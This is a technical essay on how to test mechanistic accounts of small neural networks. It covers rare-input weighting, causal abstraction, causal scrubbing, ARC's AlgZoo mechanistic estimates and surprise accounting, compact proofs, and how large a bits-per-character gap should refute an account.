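The divergence is also an average, and an average over ordinary text gives almost no weight to rare contexts. Lan and colleagues generated strings of n a's followed by n b's, where each further pair has probability 0.7. The probability that a string has at least n pairs is therefore 0.7^n. Their best trained LSTM first fails at 73 pairs, and

0.7^73 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-12

so about five strings in a trillion are long enough to expose the fault.

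A much worse network could fail completely on these strings, using 20 extra bits for every character in them. Strings with at least 73 pairs average about 152 characters, counting the end marker, so each one adds about 3,000 bits. Multiplying by the probability of such a string gives an expected 1.5 × 10^-8 extra bits per string. The average string has 5.7 characters, so the expected score rises by less than 3 billionths of a bit per character.

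A larger test text hardly helps, because making it a thousand times larger adds only about 19 pairs to its longest string. The text would need about 200 billion strings, or more than a trillion characters, before we could expect one with 73 pairs.

The same weighting affected which network Lan and colleagues selected. They weighted each validation string by its probability, so the shortest, with 22 pairs, counted about 39 million times as much as the longest, with 71.

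### Choosing the test inputs

A researcher who suspects a fault in long strings can write a long string and test it. A string with 73 pairs, which has 147 characters including the end marker, exposes the LSTM's fault. Reporting results separately for each length, or weighting every length equally, keeps the short strings from masking the results on long ones. In natural text, the equivalent of string length might be quotation length or bracket nesting depth.

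Evaluators can also test the network on inputs for which two rival accounts make different predictions. Even one such input does more to separate the accounts than any amount of text on which they agree. Suppose the LSTM's counter stops at 72 in one account and loses one count in every 73 in the other. Both accounts predict that after 73 a's the end marker will come one character early, so both fit everything the network does up to that length. After 146 a's, the first account predicts an end marker after 72 b's, and the second predicts one after about 144.

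Agreement on the inputs that the network gets wrong is a much harder test of a hand-constructed model than overall agreement. If the network and the model are each right on 95% of inputs, they must agree on at least 90%, even if they never make the same mistake. For a next-character predictor on a formal language, the mistakes are the positions where its probabilities differ most from the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, so the researcher has to look for positions where a stronger predictor does much better than the network.

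A builder may object that a simple account with a few exceptions explains more than a complicated one that reproduces every error. Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, a network that gives one wrong answer implements the algorithm that gives the same wrong answer. They also allow that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation, for instance if it leads to better predictions elsewhere. Either way, the builder needs to list the exceptions, because a reader who knows only the simple account will expect correct answers where the network gives wrong ones.

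### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested how well a simplified model's agreement with the original on familiar data carries over to new data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the network attends to, either by keeping only a few dimensions or by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster. The clustering resembles the grouping of hidden states in automaton extraction.

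The simplified model kept only four dimensions and made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A researcher who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues also compared the mistakes of an eight-dimensional version with those of the original. Both attended to the wrong depths in much the same way at shallow levels, but their errors diverged beyond depth ten, the deepest level in training.

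They repeated the experiment with transformers that predict the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention component at a time. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it was not lower on more deeply nested Java. It also fell more on closing brackets and repeated names than on spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Simplifying one component that seems to copy earlier names cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

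One likely cause is that simplification keeps what varies most, which may not be what matters on new data. In a small network studied in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping two principal components preserved an easy feature perfectly but left a harder one at chance. The harder feature needed at least four components.

These models are reduced copies of transformers, so they are much closer to the originals than a hand-built model would be. A hand-built model of a recurrent network can differ from the network in even more ways on new data, so its builder has at least as much reason to test it on that data.

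### Causal abstraction on two states

Interventions test the mechanism itself. In the theory of causal abstraction, a simple algorithm is a correct simplification of a network when changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. The theory's main tool is the interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run of the network into another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory and uses it to compare many interpretability methods.

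Suppose the account of a network trained on the Even process is that one hidden unit stores "even" or "odd". A test goes like this:

1. Run the network on a base text, 011. The automaton is in "even", so the next character is a coin toss.
2. Run the network on a source text, 01, which leaves the automaton in "odd".
3. Copy the unit's value from the source run into the base run, and leave every other unit alone.
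4. Make the matching change in the automaton by setting its state to "odd".
5. Compare the predictions. The automaton is now certain of a 1, so the network should be nearly certain too.
6. Feed a 1 to both. The automaton goes back to "even", so the network should go back to a coin toss.

The researcher repeats this with many pairs of texts, including pairs with the same parity, where the swap should change nothing. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree. For a next-character predictor, comparing whole distributions is better, since a coin toss has no most likely character. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure open, so a researcher can use the average KL divergence after a swap, in bits.

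Swapping the entire hidden state (with the memory cell, in an LSTM) would be a much weaker test. The network would behave exactly as if it had read the source text, so the result would only repeat a comparison of outputs. Swapping only part of the state is informative because it tests the account's claim that parity is stored in particular units and that the other units don't matter to it.

A correct but coarse account passes the swap test. Suppose the account is a two-state automaton that tracks "even" and "odd", but the network counts the 1s. Copying a count of 3 over a count of 2 changes the network's prediction just as switching from "even" to "odd" does. The automaton is a valid abstraction of the counter because it merges counts that have the same effect. A counting account of a network that stores only one bit fails, because nothing in the network corresponds to the difference between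 counts of 1 and 3. Rare contexts also need deliberate testing, because swaps between shorter runs won't reveal that a network loses track after ten 1s.

### Causal scrubbing on the same automaton

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, works the other way round. It replaces everything that, according to the account, should make no difference, and checks whether the network still performs as well. For the two-state automaton, the account says that the past affects the next prediction only through the current state, and that this state depends only on the previous state and the last character. The procedure is:

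1. Pick a position in the text, for example after 01, where the automaton is in "odd".
2. Pick at random another context that also ends in "odd", such as 0111. The network will use a hidden state for this context instead.
3. Rebuild that hidden state from its parts. The last character is a 1 and the state before it was "even", so take the previous hidden state from a third random context that ends in "even". Rebuild that one in the same way, and continue back to the start.
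4. Wherever the account calls part of the network irrelevant, fill in its value from a context chosen at random.
5. Let the network predict the next character at the original position from the rebuilt hidden state, and record the loss.

If the account is right, the average loss over many positions should equal the network's normal loss. Redwood Research ran this test on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On a scale where 100% is the normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, its hypotheses recovered between 72% and 88%, and the most detailed one did worst. A simple hypothesis about how another small transformer continues repeated text recovered only 35%, which rose to 86% after several corrections. The method therefore found gaps in explanations that had seemed reasonable.

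Causal scrubbing can also miss errors in an account. It uses the automaton only to decide which contexts count as alike, so an automaton with the right states and the wrong probabilities would pass. The method also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data.

The Even process shows a further weakness of using loss. The automaton's state contains everything in the past that helps predict the next character, so swapping hidden states between contexts with the same state leaves the average loss unchanged for any network, even an untrained one. The network that loses track after ten 1s would pass perfectly. The remedy is to measure how much each swap changes the network's own prediction. In about 6% of swaps between "odd" contexts, this network would have kept track in one context but not the other, so its prediction would change sharply. Redwood Research's method allows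 this measurement because it can test any average property of the network's output.

### How much freedom should the mapping have?

The parity example put the state in a single unit, but trained networks often spread a variable over many units. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the relation within each pair is either "same" or "different". Researchers could not match its units to the three-gate circuit described above until they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer.

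Allowing more complicated mappings makes the test easier to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm can be matched to any network that gives the same answers. The proof also assumes a few other conditions, chiefly that the hidden states lose no information about the input.

In practice, an account can get a perfect score even when the model cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues showed this by testing untrained language models with random weights for an algorithm that chooses which of two names completes a sentence. With a powerful nonlinear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, because the mapping had in effect learned the task itself. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model.

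Restricting researchers to linear mappings would prevent this, but it would also rule out some true accounts. Csordás and colleagues studied small GRUs that stored sequences by magnitude, which a linear mapping would have missed. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. An untrained copy of the network is a useful control here too. If the same kind of mapping fits the copy equally well, the good fit came from the mapping.

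### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Even with strict mappings, many accounts can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, including a feedforward network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute exclusive-or, the function that updates parity.

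In this network, 85 parts each computed exclusive-or perfectly after everything else was removed. These parts had 45,543 consistent readings as sets of logic gates, an average of about 536 each. A search for places where the network might carry out either of two candidate algorithms found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total.

The median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that richer behaviour rules out some accounts.

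These figures probably overstate the problem for a character-level network. Exclusive-or has only four inputs, which leaves little to tell accounts apart, while a text predictor has to respond sensibly to millions of contexts. Also, a part that can do the job alone may not be the part the whole network relies on. Even so, the experiment shows that researchers can't assume, as they often do, that no rival account would pass an intervention test that theirs passes. They need to test specific rivals. Kolen made a similar point in his objection to extracted automata.

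### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

If many descriptions fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their algorithm samples some by altering parts of each network that don't affect the behaviour in question, which produces variants with the same mechanism. It then checks how often a network's hidden representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 1 if its own variants are closer only half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

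Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-coded transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. Variants of the same program scored high with each other. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, while sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected partial similarity. For trained language models completing sentences with a name, the average was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

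A score like this could compare a hand-built network directly with a trained one. It would not work for a lookup table, which has no hidden representations to compare. The researcher must also already know which parts of each network are irrelevant, and must assume that equivalent networks have representations related by a linear transformation. The experiments used only transformers and compared hand-coded networks with each other and trained networks with each other, so it is unclear how a hand-built recurrent network would score against a trained one.

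### When prediction is enough

Some researchers reply that a model can be useful without sharing the network's mechanism. As Méloux and colleagues describe this view, if an explanation lets people predict or control a network, it may not matter that other explanations would work equally well. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, later wrote that no one had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models, and he recommended judging methods by how much they help with practical tasks.

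The reply is convincing for some uses of a hand-built model. A model used to compress text needs only a good score. One that replaces the network on familiar text to save compute needs a low divergence from the network on that kind of text, and its internal steps don't matter. A hand-built model can also be used to predict where the network is likely to go wrong, if it reproduces the network's mistakes on text the builder didn't use.

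Predictions on unfamiliar inputs are harder to defend in this way. The models in Friedman and colleagues' experiments closely matched the originals until the data changed, and nothing about their earlier agreement indicated that they would stop matching. The reply also doesn't cover guarantees that the network never fails on rare inputs, or predictions of what will happen when someone edits its weights. An account can support those only if it is right about the parts of the mechanism involved.

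Control is an intermediate case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that adding a fixed vector to a network's hidden state can steer its output even if the network never uses that direction in normal operation. An engineer can rely on the effects that tests have confirmed, but those effects are poor evidence of how the network makes its predictions when nobody intervenes.

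## Can an account predict the network's accuracy without running it?

Interventions test an account by running the network again with something changed. ARC proposes a test that doesn't need the network to run at all. In the *AlgZoo* study, which ARC published in January 2026, an explanation of a trained network is a mechanistic estimate of its loss, meaning a figure that researchers deduce from the weights instead of measuring on examples. If they understand why a network is right 95% of the time, they should be able to work out the 95%. (The study mostly estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss.)

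### Deduction against sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on N random inputs and take the fraction it answers correctly. If the true accuracy is p, the expected squared error of this estimate is p(1 - p)/N. For an accuracy of 95.3%, a thousand inputs give a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs, although a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator can count only the inputs it has checked, so with 20-bit inputs its estimate is 100/2^20, or about 0.0001. That estimate can rise to 1 only if there is a structural reason why the other inputs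 also produce 1 and the estimator is given it.

ARC usually judges an estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of the network, some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. An explanation could trivially satisfy this by containing the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. For a single small network, an alternative that takes little computation is to add noise to the weights and average the method's squared error over many noisy copies, so that one lucky estimate doesn't count as success.

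### Counting surprise

ARC's other measure is surprise accounting, which counts how many bits of coincidence remain once the explanation is known:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

A check that had a 1 in 2^k chance of succeeding adds k bits, so one that had an even chance adds 1 bit. The second term measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is if the explanation is true.

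ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* analyzes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible settings of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin toss and carries 1 bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit and raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 3/4, which reduces the surprise of the outputs to 256 × log2(4/3), or about 106 bits.

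| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always true. The pattern of NOT gates is a correct and necessary part of this explanation, but on its own it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit.

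ARC considers a network fully understood if the explanation's total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. By this standard, a lookup table can be a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. Surprise accounting, like the description length that Lan and colleagues used, counts both the complexity of the explanation and what it leaves unexplained.

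### Ten parameters and 40 bits

The *AlgZoo* networks range from 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC spent longest on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each reads numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and updates its hidden state by

h_(t+1) = ReLU(W h_t + w x_t)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. At the end, an output matrix gives each position a score, and the highest score is the network's answer.

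The smallest of the three networks that ARC analysed has two hidden units and 10 parameters, and takes two numbers as input, x and then y. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC rescaled the units so that their input weights were +1 and -1, which doesn't change the network's answers. The difference between the two scores is then ax - by, where a and b are positive and depend only on which units are on.

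There are six cases, three for positive x and three for negative x. In four of them, only one unit is on at the end, and the case determines which of x and y is larger. The network is right in these four because the correct one of a and b is larger. In the other two cases, both units are on and either x or y may be larger, so a and b must be equal for the network to always be right. They are equal only to about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11).

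The error rate follows from this mismatch. On a graph of y against x, the network should change its answer along the diagonal line x = y. Its actual boundary is a different line on each side of the origin, at an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian to the diagonal. The two wedges between the boundary and the diagonal add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π in a full circle. Normally distributed pairs are equally likely to fall in any direction from the origin, so the network is wrong on about one pair in 2π × 2,048, or one in 13,000. ARC measured very nearly the same rate. Estimating it as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of pairs.

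The surprise of this explanation comes from three sets of checks:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which of a and b is larger in the four easy cases.
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, because two numbers match to 1 part in 2^11 by luck about once in 2^11 tries.

The total is about 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC considers it plausible that training also applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to push a and b together, but ARC didn't measure this separately.

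The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand: setting every weight to 1 or -1 makes the scores exactly y - x and x - y. After reading 3 and 5, for example, the network gives the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of -2, and correctly picks the first. But this hand-built network doesn't predict the trained network's errors. Predicting those errors also requires including the mismatch of 1 part in 2,048.

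### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, while a hand-built version reaches 99.99%. Checking every combination of active units would still be possible, but it would take too many bits to count as a good explanation. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle several cases at once, and produced two estimates of the accuracy that need different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

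Case-by-case checking becomes infeasible soon after that. A network with 16 hidden units that reads ten numbers has 160 on/off switches over the whole sequence, and so up to 2^160 combinations of settings. Its 432 weights take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, and training can't have applied more bits of optimisation than the weights can store. An explanation that requires checking more than about 14,000 independent facts therefore can't count as full understanding of this network.

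### The running-maximum circuit

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for small groups of neurons that do something recognisable. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 have almost no input from the other neurons, and their updates are approximately

n2 ← n2 + n4

n4 ← ReLU(x - n2 - n4)

where x is the number just read, and the right-hand sides use the old values. Suppose that n2 + n4 is the largest number so far. Neuron 2 stores that number, and neuron 4 stores how far x exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. Their new sum is therefore the new maximum. The sum starts at 0, so negative numbers never affect it.

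Three more neurons use this maximum:

n6 ← ReLU(n2 - x)

n7 ← ReLU(n2 + n4 - x)

n1 ← ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 - n7 - x)

This is what the formulas give for a sequence that begins 3, 1, 5, 2:

| Number read | n2 | n4 | n6 | n7 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Adding the latest number, 2, back to the last three columns of the final row gives 3, 5 and 5. The 5 from neuron 7 is the maximum of the whole sequence. The 3 from neuron 6 is the maximum without the previous number, and the 5 from neuron 1 is the maximum without the number before that. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Neuron 6 leaves out the 5, so its 3 is the second-largest number in the sequence.

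ARC generalised this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden units and reaches 99% accuracy. The trained network has only 16 hidden units, so the hand-built one can't be a unit-by-unit copy of it. The circuit above accounts for five of those 16, and most of the other 11 have denser connections and no known counterpart in the hand-built design. The formulas are approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how their errors build up over ten steps.

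The hand-built network's 99% accuracy is a poor estimate of the trained network's 95.3%. It is off by 3.7 percentage points, and an estimate from running the trained network on about 33 random sequences would have the same expected squared error. When the study came out, ARC had no adequate estimate for the trained network and said that matching sampling on the larger *AlgZoo* networks would be a major breakthrough. ARC set the 432-parameter network as a public challenge.

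### Attempts since

Readers began posting analyses in reply. One reader modelled neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fitted the neurons' activity with an R² of 0.992, but the reader hadn't yet worked out how the weights produce this behaviour or how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

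Martin Keane found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network processes a sequence, and that the output layer converts the angle along the spiral into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size distinguishes whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Keane also noticed that the pattern of active units is quite stable after a large input. With the pattern fixed, every step is linear, so the steps multiply into a single matrix that standard methods can analyse. Each pair of positions for the two largest numbers needs its own matrix.

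When asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate, Keane replied that it was getting close, but the posts don't include an estimate to compare with 95.3%. One obstacle is that the smaller inputs must contribute to the network's errors, because it becomes 100% accurate when every input except the two largest is set to zero. An analysis that leaves out the smaller inputs will predict too high an accuracy.

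ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied feedforward networks with normally distributed inputs. Their method describes the activity in each layer by its averages, its covariances and, for more precision, higher-order statistics called cumulants. It then uses the weights to calculate the same statistics for the next layer. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, they prove that the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. (The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments mainly used ReLU.)

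In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method is particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With the compute needed for 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. A similar estimate for a recurrent network could reveal faults that ordinary test strings almost never expose, such as the failure of Lan and colleagues' LSTM at 73 pairs.

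None of this covers the 432-parameter network, which is trained and only 16 units wide. Wu and colleagues list both trained networks and narrow ones among the open problems. The network also applies the same weights at all ten steps. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random feedforward ones because this reuse of weights can create more structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimates that compete with sampling on several other random problems, and ARC has started a contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random feedforward networks.

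### Compact proofs

Researchers can also use an account to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy instead of estimating it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A better account should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading any mechanistic explanation this way, however researchers found it.

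Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that use different amounts of this account, and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
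|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention to avoid checking every trio | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for parts that hardly vary | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row relies on how this kind of transformer averages the numbers it attends to. If the transformer is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them. The proof is therefore about four million times shorter than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With sequences of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, but the shorter proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

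The account was more accurate for some of the 151 transformers than for others. Transformers whose attention weights were closer to the simple pattern it describes tended to get higher guarantees from proofs of the same length. This is fairly direct evidence that a guarantee can measure how faithful an account is, although the relationship was loose (R² of 0.41 in the clearest case).

The main obstacle is noise, meaning the many small effects that the account leaves out. A proof must bound the error as if these effects combined in the worst possible way. If ten parts of a network each have an unexplained effect of up to 0.1, the worst-case total is 1.0, while independent effects of that size would typically add up to about 0.3. Multiplying matrices widens this gap. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders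 of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

ARC concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0s, but that is a reasonable estimate until someone finds a pattern. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this reasoning to the same kind of transformer, approximating the error terms instead of assuming their worst-case values. According to ARC, the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are. Unlike valid proofs, however, the estimates can be wrong in either direction because of an overlooked pattern.

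Recurrence might make proofs harder or easier. Errors can build up at every character, so a worst-case bound could become useless within a few steps. But a network that tracks parity with two stable states could have a very short proof. Suppose a researcher finds an "even" region and an "odd" region of hidden states, and proves that a 0 always keeps the state in its region and a 1 always moves it to the other. If the network also starts in "even" and gives the right output throughout each region, it will answer correctly for strings of any length. Stable fixed points help because they shrink small errors before the next character arrives.

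### What carries over to text

An account can predict a network's bits per character (BPC) directly if the source of the text is known. The earlier figure of 0.677 for the network that loses track of parity after ten 1s is such a prediction. An account that left out this failure would predict 0.667.

For natural text, part of the answer has to come from data, because analysing a network's weights cannot reveal how often Tolstoy uses quotation marks. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher suggests learning about the data source from samples while keeping the analysis of the network mechanistic. Unlike the network's weights, the data has not been optimised to look good, or possibly to mislead. If the inputs come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, for instance, a researcher can estimate the mean from samples and then deduce the network's average output. This should be more accurate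 than running the same samples through the network, though the ARC researcher says ARC has spent little time on such problems.

The equivalent for text would be to fit a model of the source and deduce the network's BPC on text from that model. An n-gram table is simple enough for this, but it wouldn't generate quotations of realistic length, so the estimate would miss whatever the network gains by remembering an opening quotation mark. A source model with such patterns might be as hard to analyse as the network. Text generated by the trained network itself avoids this problem, because the network's weights completely determine the source.

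If a hand-built model's numbers come from the trained network's weights, its BPC on real text can also serve as an estimate of the network's BPC, and the gap between the two scores is the error of that estimate. A gap of 0.06 gives a squared error of 0.0036. If the network's loss varies from character to character with a standard deviation of 2 bits, as in the earlier example, running the network on about 1,100 independent characters would give an equally good estimate. Correlations in the text could raise that number, but even 100,000 characters would be a small test set. A gap that looks small by other standards can therefore be a large error when the goal is to predict the network's accuracy.

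A hand-built model can also easily match a single overall score by luck, so it is worth keeping ARC's requirement that researchers be able to answer many questions with one explanation. For example, a researcher could use the hand-built model to predict the trained network's bits per character (BPC) separately inside quotations, at line ends and after rare words.

According to Gross and colleagues, compact proofs can be adapted to cover log loss instead of accuracy with little extra work, and they also extend to other input distributions. But running the network once on a fixed test text gives the exact BPC, so a proof would be worth having only if it covered far more text than anyone could run the network on.

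### Is this too much to ask?

ARC's standard can seem irrelevant to the many researchers who want interpretability to help with practical tasks, because it gives almost no credit for partial knowledge. The running-maximum circuit is a real discovery about the 432-parameter network, and someone could use it to predict what happens when neuron 4 fails, but it doesn't yet yield a competitive estimate of accuracy. Measuring ordinary accuracy also takes little compute. And an explanation that meets the standard may not help a person understand the network, since ARC allows it to be as large and unreadable as the network. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

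ARC replies that sampling works badly for rare failures, which may be the ones that matter most. It also argues that large language models can easily do the *AlgZoo* tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should first be able to understand a network with 432 parameters. That is a good argument against claims of full understanding, but most practical uses don't depend on such claims. A hand-built text model that fails ARC's test may still be right about the mechanisms it includes. The failure shows that it leaves out something that affects the score, so its builder can't use it to predict how often the trained network will fail on untested inputs.

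## How large a discrepancy should refute an account?

No published work appears to set a threshold in bits per character (BPC) beyond which a mechanistic account of a recurrent network fails. A single threshold wouldn't suit every account, because accounts are meant to explain different things. A gap of 0.06 BPC refutes the claim that a hand-built model reproduces a network exactly. The same gap may be acceptable in a model meant to capture most of what the network does, and it is almost no evidence about whether a particular group of units keeps track of brackets.

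### Three kinds of claim

An account may claim that the hand-built model exactly matches the trained network, giving the same predictions on every input apart from rounding. A single input where the two differ beyond rounding refutes this claim, as does a score gap in either direction that is clearly not zero. Equal scores don't establish an exact match. For example, Lan and colleagues' hand-built counter and their best trained LSTM had almost the same loss but disagreed on long strings.

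For most accounts of a text predictor, the builder can claim at most that the account is approximately complete, meaning that anything it leaves out has little effect. One odd context can't refute that claim. The evidence against it is either a total discrepancy larger than the builder allowed or a pattern in the errors. A gap of 0.06 that comes in tiny amounts from every sort of context may only mean that the hand-built model's probabilities are slightly inaccurate. But if nearly all of the same gap comes from text inside quotation marks, the account has missed a mechanism.

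An account may also claim only that one mechanism does one job, for instance that certain units record an open bracket and the network uses them to predict the closing one. If resetting those units left the bracket predictions unchanged, that would count heavily against the claim. A large overall gap would be only weak evidence against it, because the gap may come from other things the network does that the account doesn't cover.

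Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a valid mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that it yields predictions a test could contradict. They argue that there is no general answer to how precise those predictions must be. A guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than a crude attempt to steer one. Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim is that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one also needs a given metric for precision. So the claim that an account is "approximately complete" is not falsifiable until its builder has stated both the metric and the tolerance. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about a network's faults requires, among other things, clear criteria for success or failure, and concludes that many current mechanistic interpretations fall short.

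### Five yardsticks for one gap

Take again the hand-built model that scores 1.56 BPC against the trained network's 1.50 and a baseline's 2.00, and suppose that the test text has a million characters. When the researchers retrain the network from other random seeds, which change its initial weights and the order of its training data, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.01. Five yardsticks give very different impressions of the same gap:

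| Yardstick | The gap of 0.06 BPC |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | 12 to 120 standard errors |
| Spread between retrained networks | 6 standard deviations |
| Share of the gap closed | 88% closed, 12% left |
| Trained network with the same score | Perhaps half the size |
| Total length | 60,000 bits, plus the length of the account |

### Sampling error

We can estimate sampling error with standard theory and no further training. If the difference between the two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits across characters, as in the earlier example, the standard error is 0.0005 bits for independent characters and 0.005 bits for strongly correlated ones, both too small to explain the gap.

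That settles only whether the account is exact. The standard error shrinks as the test text grows, but the gap does not, so every imperfect model fails on enough text. A builder can also help an account pass by testing it on less text. With the same strong correlation and only 28,000 characters, a gap of 0.06 would be two standard errors, and a lenient evaluator might accept the account. Sampling error is therefore useful for checking the measurement, but it can't determine how large a gap to tolerate.

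### Retrained networks

The variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed seems a more natural scale for judging the discrepancy. If a hand-built model scores as close to the network as another training run does, its builder can argue that the remaining discrepancy is an accident of training and needs no explanation. Here, the hand-built model is well outside that range.

Researchers rarely train enough networks to know how much their scores vary. Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, measured the BPC of several recurrent designs on a small Shakespeare corpus, among other tasks, and averaged over three to five seeds. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.01 estimated from five networks is compatible with a true value from 0.006 to 0.029. With three networks, the range is 0.005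 to 0.063, so researchers could not rule out a spread as large as the gap.

A more serious objection is that networks with nearly equal scores can differ in other ways. McCann (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, 2026) trained small transformers from several seeds to almost perfect accuracy on a bracket task, then used one network to predict how much each component mattered in the others. Even with the networks' weights aligned as well as possible, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.52 to 0.69.

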